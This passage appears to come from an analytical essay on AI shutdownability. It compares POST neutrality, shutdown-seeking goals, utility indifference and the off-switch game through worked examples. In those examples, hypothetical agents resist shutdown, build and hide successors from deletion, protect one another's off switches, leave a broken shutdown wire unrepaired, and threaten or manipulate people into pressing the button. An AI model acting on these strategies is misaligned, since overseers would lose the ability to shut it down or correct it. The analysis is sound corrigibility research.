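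The objection is therefore right about the gridworlds but overstates the likely loss elsewhere. An owner who wants a longer run can usually leave the agent on. A loss remains when the agent would have to act to get more time. If the robot could work until eight by filling in a one-minute request form, it wouldn't do so, even if its owner would gladly approve the request. Cullen and colleagues leave measuring how much agents achieve when longer runs count in their favour to future work, so nobody yet knows how large this loss is.

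### Threats stop working

An agent that ignores how long it will run also loses a reason to behave well. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance can work, which earns $1 now, or steal, which earns $2. The chance that it is shut down before the next step is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. If it is still on at that step, it earns another $100. A standard agent works, because working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early.

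This is the danger described earlier for agents with nothing to lose, but here training causes it, even when good behaviour would almost certainly keep the agent on. Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless in this way. He replies that people can shut such an agent down and retrain it to value not stealing. If retraining reduces the value of stealing from 2 to 0, the agent will work instead of stealing. Only POST has to succeed at the first attempt, because people can correct everything else later.

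The reply is convincing for harm that people notice and can repair. It is less convincing for a theft that nobody discovers or damage that nobody can undo, because the agent has already done the harm by the time it accepts shutdown. Other penalties would still work, though. For example, if the user lost $5 whenever the agent stole, whether or not the agent was still running, stealing would be worse at both run lengths.

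### When the shutdown really is fixed

An agent with no leverage over its shutdown wouldn't resist it even without POST. Its goal determines what it does with its remaining time, and POST doesn't restrict what the agent values about a run. In Thornley's example of a misaligned agent, the agent tries to create as many paperclips as possible, which could include paperclips made after it has stopped.

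For such agents, neutrality can make misconduct more likely. In the earlier example, a robot could weld the coffee machine's switch in place, which would produce 30 more cups after the robot's end but carry a 60% risk of immediate shutdown. A standard agent does this only when fewer than 10 hours remain. A neutral agent with 20 hours left compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. If it shuts down at once, welding yields 30 cups instead of none, and if it runs for all 20 hours, welding yields 130 instead of 100. Welding yields more in both cases, so the neutral agent would weld the switch on the first day.

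An announced deadline gives a standard agent a reason to concentrate on quick results. A Neutrality+ agent still gives each possible run length the weight it learned in training, so the announcement alone gives it no reason to rush. However, if skipping checks would increase its output at every run length, it has a reason to skip them from the start.

### Successors

A neutral agent may also build other agents. In the earlier example, an agent with 10 steps left could spend 3 of them building a successor that would make 50 units, raising the agent's total from 10 units to 57. Building the successor is also better at every shorter length that leaves time to finish it. A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent won't do this.

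An agent might even build a successor to resist shutdown. In Thornley's example, a coin toss will determine whether an agent's last step is worth $0 or $3. If it is worth $0, the agent will certainly reach that step, but if it is worth $3, people will probably shut the agent down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that would prevent this early shutdown. Long runs would then be more likely to include the $3 step, which raises their average value from $2.50 to $3.33. A neutral agent compares averages at each run length, so it builds the robot if doing so is free or cheap enough. If the robot costs $1, the average with it is only $2.33, and the agent doesn't build it.

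Thornley responds to the worry about successors by arguing that the easiest successor to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral. A capable successor without this trait would probably need training, and the agent would then face the same problem human developers face in giving it the right goal. People could also watch for such training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

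This is a good reason to expect copies not to protect themselves, but they might protect each other. Suppose two neutral robots both count every cup that anyone brings. The first could lock the room that holds the second's off switch, which would lose 3 cups but cut the second's chance of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1. If the second would bring 20 cups in the afternoon, locking the room gains 5 cups on average after subtracting the 3 lost, however long the first robot runs. The second robot would have the same kind of reason to prevent the first's shutdown, even though each is neutral about its own.

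The agent might not need to train anything, either. It could give its files and instructions to a model that another company had already built without POST, or write to people who share its goal. An agent whose job is to train models already has the tools and permission it needs. Neutrality might then weaken from one model to the next, as the preference for owls did in the experiment by Vo and colleagues.

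Thornley's other reply is that a neutral agent won't give anything up to make early shutdown less likely, so it won't bother to hide the successor it is building. People will probably notice and can then intervene. This reply holds if they only shut down the agent, but they would probably delete the successor too, and the agent isn't neutral about that.

Suppose people would find and delete an openly built successor 90% of the time, making it worth 5 units on average. Over 10 steps, the agent would get 7 units from its own work and 5 from the successor, a total of 12. If it spent 2 of those steps hiding the successor, and this cut the chance of deletion to 10%, it would get 5 units from its own work and 45 from the successor, a total of 50. Hiding the successor gives a higher total for every run length that leaves time to finish hiding it, so a neutral agent has a reason to do so.

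Developers could close part of this gap by sending one shutdown signal to an agent and everything it has started, and defining the length of a run as the time until that signal. The agent would then be neutral about how long the whole group runs, and copies would have no reason to protect each other from the signal. This would cover helpers on the developers' own computers, but not a model that another company runs or a letter to someone who shares the agent's goal.

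## Agents that want shutdown, do not mind it, or defer to the person ordering it

POST training leaves an agent with no preference about how long it runs. Three other designs change how much the agent values shutdown. An agent has a reason to resist only if it values continuing to run (U in the leverage formula) more than shutting down (P). Designers could give the agent a goal that makes P greater than U, compensate it for shutting down so that the two are equal, or leave it unsure which is greater until a person decides.

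In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain why they want to change the agent's goals instead of just blocking its escape. They think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". Such a system would keep searching for a way out, which they consider dangerous even if everyone expects the search to fail. An unavoidable shutdown stops the search only when the agent is convinced that there is no way out.

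### Wanting to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would be useless if it could press its own off button right away, so people would have to restrict its access, for example by locking the button in a safe until the system had done enough work. If the system learned to crack the safe, it would turn itself off, so the goal works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

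Goldstein and Robinson see two other advantages. Shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. Developers can define it as computer use below some threshold, for instance, and reward a system in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. Shutdown also ends the pursuit of the goal, because a system that has shut down can't do anything to make sure it succeeded. A system that wants at least a thousand paperclips, by contrast, may go on making more because it can never be quite certain that it has a thousand.

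Training could still teach the system to value pressing the button itself, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing. Martin and colleagues suggest setting the scale of the rewards so that the agent wants shutdown. They study a version of AIXI that already knows how its environment works, and so does not overestimate its chance of surviving. For this agent, dying is worth the same as receiving a reward of 0 forever.

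By Theorem 7, an agent whose rewards are never negative avoids any action that means certain, immediate death. By Theorem 8, an agent whose rewards are always negative takes such an action whenever it can. Both theorems assume that the agent always has some action whose value isn't zero. Suppose an agent can either die at once or work for ten steps at one of two jobs, which earn 0.8 and 0.3 per step.

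| | Original rewards | Every reward reduced by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Better job | 8 | −2 |
| Worse job | 3 | −7 |
| Immediate death | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, and the better job still beats the worse one by 5. But the value of death stays at zero, so death goes from the worst option to the best. Martin and colleagues think this could make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough, without anyone having to specify a trigger. They also warn that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to die.

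### Manipulating people into pressing the button

An agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach the shutdown button may try to get people to press it. Soares and colleagues point out that people press shutdown buttons when a system behaves badly, so the agent could have a reason to do harm on purpose.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a problem with the agent's surroundings, which people can correct after each failure. If a system meant to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, its developers can build the next version so that disturbing pictures are a less effective way to get shut down than drawing the animals. One method is a slow shutdown, in which people cut the system's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone or hasten its shutdown, but don't turn it off completely.

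Suppose an agent values being off at 1, multiplied by 0.99 for every step it has to wait. If it works honestly, people will turn it off after 50 steps, which is worth 0.61. If it makes a threat, there is a 70% chance that they turn it off at once and a 30% chance that they ignore it and it goes back to work. The threat is worth 0.88, so the agent makes it. If the shutdown after a threat instead takes 200 steps, the threat is worth only 0.28, and the agent does better by working.

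The reply depends on people keeping to this policy, which means leaving a misbehaving system on, at low power, when the natural reaction is to shut it down. An agent that could threaten something bad enough might expect them to give in. The argument that developers can learn from each failure also assumes that every failure can be repaired.

To avoid the problem in deployed systems, Goldstein and Robinson also suggest that developers could use shutdown-seeking systems to test their methods, then build systems with ordinary goals once they trusted those methods. This would spare users the manipulation but also remove the tripwire.

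### A safety valve

Conitzer's 2026 conference paper *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* develops the tripwire further. In his design, the system sits inside two nested sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weaker, so that a system with any worrying ability could break out and reach a simple, reliable off switch just outside it. The system's primary goal is to shut itself down with this switch. If it can't, its secondary goal is to be helpful.

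Each dangerous ability needs its own route to shutdown. If people worry that the system might gain unrestricted access to the internet, they can set up a public website that shuts it down after a single visit, and tell it the address. If they worry about manipulation, they can let it shut itself down by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating the people it talks to.

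Conitzer shows informally that people using this arrangement would never create a dangerous system, provided that four assumptions hold:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
- People will test a system with abilities between the two before they try anything stronger.
- That system will break out and press the switch immediately.
- People will then stop building stronger systems.

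The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, which Conitzer presents as a list of what could go wrong. The last assumption may be the least realistic. A company whose product keeps turning itself off has an obvious reason to strengthen the inner sandbox, and doing so a few times would eliminate the safety valve.

The system might also cause problems before it presses the switch. It might delay while it makes the world more favourable to its plan, or launch other AI systems to make sure it stays off. It might waste effort looking for a way to shut itself down, or find one only after years of useful work, when people have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that a system will either solve at once or never solve.

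### Rewards for getting closer to shutdown

Developers often speed up training by rewarding progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that when the goal is shutdown, an agent rewarded for steps towards it may instead stay on to keep collecting the reward.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for shutting down and 0.5 for each step of preparation, such as saving files. With a discount factor of 0.99, preparing for one step and then shutting down is worth 10.4. Preparing forever is worth 50, so the agent would keep saving its files and never shut down.

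Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for a model with three states. The agent waits in an ordinary state for a long time, passes through an intermediate state where it loses 1, and then reaches a goal that gives a large reward and sends it back to the start. If the reward function gives the intermediate state even a little credit for leading to the goal, the best policy under that function is to stay there forever, provided the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. This is the worst possible result under the true reward. The theorem covers only that model, and the shutdown case is an informal illustration. But they also describe earlier experiments in which an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder indefinitely because its learned reward function rewarded being close to the key.

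### When an agent that wants shutdown knows the date

An agent that wants to be off cannot delay an unavoidable shutdown past its date, but it may be able to bring the date forward. Whether it tries depends on how much it minds waiting. If the agent values being off at 1 and multiplies this by 0.99 for each step it has to wait, a certain shutdown in 100 steps is worth 0.37 to it, and it could gain 0.63 by getting itself turned off now. With ten steps left, it could gain only 0.10. Its incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down early is therefore strongest when the date is far away.

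If the agent only wants to be off eventually, the certain date already satisfies it, so it has no reason to hurry. It also has no reason to work, because people can't reward it with something it will get anyway. Conitzer's valve would also fail with this goal, because a system whose primary goal was sure to be met could pursue its secondary goal even after it became able to break out. His version avoids this by making quick shutdown the goal, but that gives the system a reason to bring the date forward by other means.

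The owner rewards the agent with an earlier shutdown, but can bring the shutdown forward by less as the scheduled date approaches. An agent with 100 steps left has a reason to finish a 20-step job if its owner will turn it off afterwards. An agent with 15 steps left has no reason to do the job, because it will be shut down before it can finish.

An agent that wants to be shut down has no reason, from that goal, to care what happens to the world once it is off for good. This is an advantage over an agent that wants the office to have coffee even after its shutdown, and so has a reason to influence what happens then. But if people keep the agent's weights and might restart it, an agent that wants to stay off has a reason to destroy the weights. Goldstein and Robinson mention a more extreme case, in which an agent regards all its copies and similar systems as itself and tries to destroy the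 world to make sure they are all off.

### Not minding shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI can still misbehave, but it must first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues put this idea in a simple mathematical model. The agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, then acts again. It values outcomes by its normal goal unless someone has pressed the button, in which case it values shutting down by an amount the designers choose. They prove that if this amount is low enough, the agent will give something up to make a press less likely, and if it is high enough, the agent will give something up to make a press more likely.

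The original coffee example shows both effects. Shutting down at noon would lose the robot 20 cups. Locking the side room cuts the chance of shutdown at noon from 0.5 to 0.1 but loses the robot 3 cups. Suppose the robot could also spend the time for 3 cups annoying its owner until she was certain to throw the switch. The table shows the value of each option in cups.

| Payment for shutting down | Leave the switch alone | Lock the side room | Annoy the owner |
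|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | −3 |
| 20 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| 40 | 30 | 19 | 37 |

The robot locks the room if it gets no reward for being shut down, and annoys its owner if the reward is 40. A reward of 20 equals what it would gain by staying on, so it expects 20 whether or not she throws the switch, and locking the room or annoying her would only lose it 3 cups.

Goldstein and Robinson object that it would be very hard to train an AI with exactly the right balance between its normal goal and shutdown. In this example, the balance needn't be exact because interfering takes time, so the robot leaves the switch alone for any payment between 12.5 and 26 cups. But the range narrows as interfering gets quicker. If interfering took the robot only as long as 0.1 cups does, the payment would have to be between 19.75 and 20.2 cups.

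### Why nobody looks after the button

The robot is also indifferent to whether the switch works. Suppose a wire in the switch comes loose, and reattaching it would take as long as making 1 cup of coffee. If the robot reattaches the wire, it expects 19 cups' worth of value whether or not its owner throws the switch. If it leaves the wire loose, it expects 20. It therefore leaves the wire loose, and it would take the wire if it could use it to fix the coffee machine. Soares and colleagues think that an agent should instead tend to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell people that the button is broken, and that any helpers it builds should obey shutdown commands too.

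How much the robot neglects depends on how designers set the reward for shutdown. If the robot receives a fixed 20 only when it shuts down as ordered, it has a reason to maintain whatever it needs to power itself down, but it is indifferent to whether the order can reach it.

Designers could instead recalculate the utility added for shutdown as circumstances change. The LessWrong wiki entry *utility indifference* describes a version in which this added utility equals the highest utility the agent could expect if nobody pressed the button, minus the highest it could expect under its shutdown goal if someone did. If the robot's power-down mechanism broke, the second amount would fall and the added utility would rise by the same amount, so the robot would have no reason to maintain the mechanism either.

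According to the wiki entry, researchers now believe this version is flawed because the formula subtracts one of the agent's own utilities. More generally, when a compensating reward rises as the agent's prospects get worse, the agent may find ways to gain from bad prospects.

### Indifference with a fixed date

If the owner is certain to throw the switch at noon, the payment is unnecessary. The robot can't change whether she throws the switch, so it would leave the switch alone anyway. Other unavoidable shutdowns can make the payment too large to keep the robot indifferent. Suppose the power to the office will go off for good at noon, and the robot's payment is still fixed at 20. If its owner throws the switch before then, the robot receives 20. If she doesn't, it receives nothing, because it can't bring coffee without power. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 10 and annoying her is worth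 17, so the robot annoys her to get switched off.

The right payment would now be zero, since the robot has no afternoon to lose. The recalculated payment would drop to zero automatically, while someone would have to remember to adjust a fixed payment whenever a deadline changed.

As with POST, the robot keeps its normal goal, so it may still have a reason to weld the coffee machine's switch in place or build a successor before it shuts down. The owner can't deter this by threatening to switch the robot off early, because the robot would receive full compensation.

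### Deferring to a person's decision

An agent might also accept shutdown because it thinks the person ordering it knows something it doesn't. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot wants whatever its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the owner choose whether to switch it off.

Suppose the coffee robot is considering moving the coffee machine to another floor. It believes there is a 60% chance that the move would be worth 10 cups of coffee to its owner and a 40% chance that it would be as bad for her as losing 10. Moving the machine without asking has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2 cups, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot leaves the decision to her, and she allows the move only when it would be good for her, the expected value is 6 cups, 4 more than if it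 moves the machine without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, asking is never worse for the robot than the alternatives if the person always makes the right choice. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad, because the person's decision gives it information. The robot accepts being switched off because it can infer from that decision that its plan was bad.

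But people make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should ask only if e is below 40%. If it were 95% sure the plan was good, it should ask only if e were below 5%. In this example, where the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers when it thinks its owner is less likely than the robot to be wrong about the plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that takes a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that a robot with no doubts at all never does best by deferring to a person who sometimes errs, because asking her only adds a chance of the worse outcome.

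Designers who try to solve this by making the robot less sure of itself risk making it inefficient. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty asks about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that, beyond a certain point, more uncertainty reduces the value the robot can produce, and that the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

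Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty helps in the cases that matter most. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and it is unsure what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and it would resist being turned off while it drugged people, because it is unsure only about how to satisfy them, not about the mistaken instruction to do so.

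### Neth's objection

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows how small a chance of error can be enough to stop a robot from deferring. He adapts an example from Stuart Russell in which a robot, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10 and asking has an expected value of 18, so Rob asks.

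Now suppose the range is −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob should book without asking if the chance that her answer is misleading is more than about 1.2%. That is a small margin, because she might misspeak, lie, or be wrong about what she wants.

Rob may still be willing to listen. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, listening and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. Asking in the game is worth less because it commits Rob to obeying. Neth concludes that an agent can value information about people's wishes without having any reason to give them control.

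He also questions whether an agent would always value the information. An agent whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. An agent may also reasonably doubt that it will process the evidence correctly, because exact updating by Bayes' rule is often too demanding for any real computer.

The objection is strong against the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference, but weaker against the hope that uncertainty usually helps. Neth accepts that robots might defer most of the time, but replies that a single refusal could be catastrophic if the robot was about to do something irreversible. Whether the robot refuses depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, which may be as hard to get right as the reward function that the game was meant to replace.

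*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the earlier assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. Letting the two communicate never lowers the value they can expect together. But when they can exchange only a limited amount of information, the best strategy with communication can have the robot defer less than it would without. For example, a short message from the person could tell the robot just enough to act without her.

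### What a request to shut down changes

Thorstad's point that a request to shut down is evidence of danger rests on similar reasoning. Suppose the coffee robot thinks there is a 1% chance that running through the afternoon would cause a fire as bad as losing 1,000 cups, and that otherwise it would bring 20 cups. Staying on is worth 9.8 cups on average, so the robot would rather run.

Now its owner asks it to shut down. If she would ask in 90% of the cases where a fire was coming and in 5% of the cases where none was, the robot should raise its estimate of the chance of fire from 1% to 15%. Staying on is then worth about −137 cups, so the robot wants to be off.

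Neth's point about initial beliefs applies here too. A badly overconfident robot has the least reason to respect an off switch, even though it most needs one. If the robot had started with an estimate of 0.01%, the same request would raise that estimate only to 0.18%, and staying on would still be worth 18 cups.

Thorstad argues that a request can also change what an agent prefers, apart from any evidence it carries. An agent that cares about people's wishes distinguishes between carrying on and carrying on after someone has asked it to stop. It therefore violates a condition of Thornley's First Theorem, that the agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects a catastrophe must explain why an agent would care so little about people's wishes that it would ignore an emphatic warning. This argument shifts the burden of proof,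 but it doesn't show how to train an agent that cares enough.

### Why a scheduled shutdown carries no warning

The argument from evidence works only if the shutdown depends on what the agent is doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the same distinction by contrasting a person at the switch with a lightning strike. A shutdown scheduled in advance is more like the lightning. If the power goes off at noon on Friday whether or not a fire is coming, the date is equally likely in both cases, so the robot's estimate stays at 1% and it still prefers to keep running.

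An agent that readily obeys an order to stop might therefore try to postpone a retirement date. Nobody set the date because of anything the agent did wrong, so the agent learns nothing about its conduct from it, and it may believe that people would be better off if it stayed. This does no harm if the agent can't affect the date. But many published dates can change, and an agent whose reason to defer depends on evidence about its conduct lacks that reason in the cases where it has some influence over the date.

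A date can be informative in other ways. If the owner scheduled the shutdown because a newer robot makes better coffee, the date is evidence that she has little to gain from keeping the old one, though this evidence weakens if circumstances change after she sets the date. She can also review the robot's work shortly before the date and tell it that she has decided not to extend. Because that decision is recent and depends on how the robot has behaved, the robot has the same kind of reason to accept it as it would have to accept an order to stop. An agent that respects people's wishes for their own sake has a reason to accept the date even if the date is not evidence of anything.

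A deferring robot has a reason to ask its owner before it builds a successor or welds a switch in place, because her answer would tell it whether she wanted these things. A deadline weakens that reason if asking takes time. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that moving the coffee machine would be worth 10 cups to its owner, and otherwise it would be as bad as losing 10. Moving the machine at once is worth 6, and asking first is normally worth 8. But if the robot has an hour left and she takes half of it to reply, the move has only half as long to do good, and asking is worth 4. With an hour left, the robot would ask only if she could answer within about a quarter of an hour.
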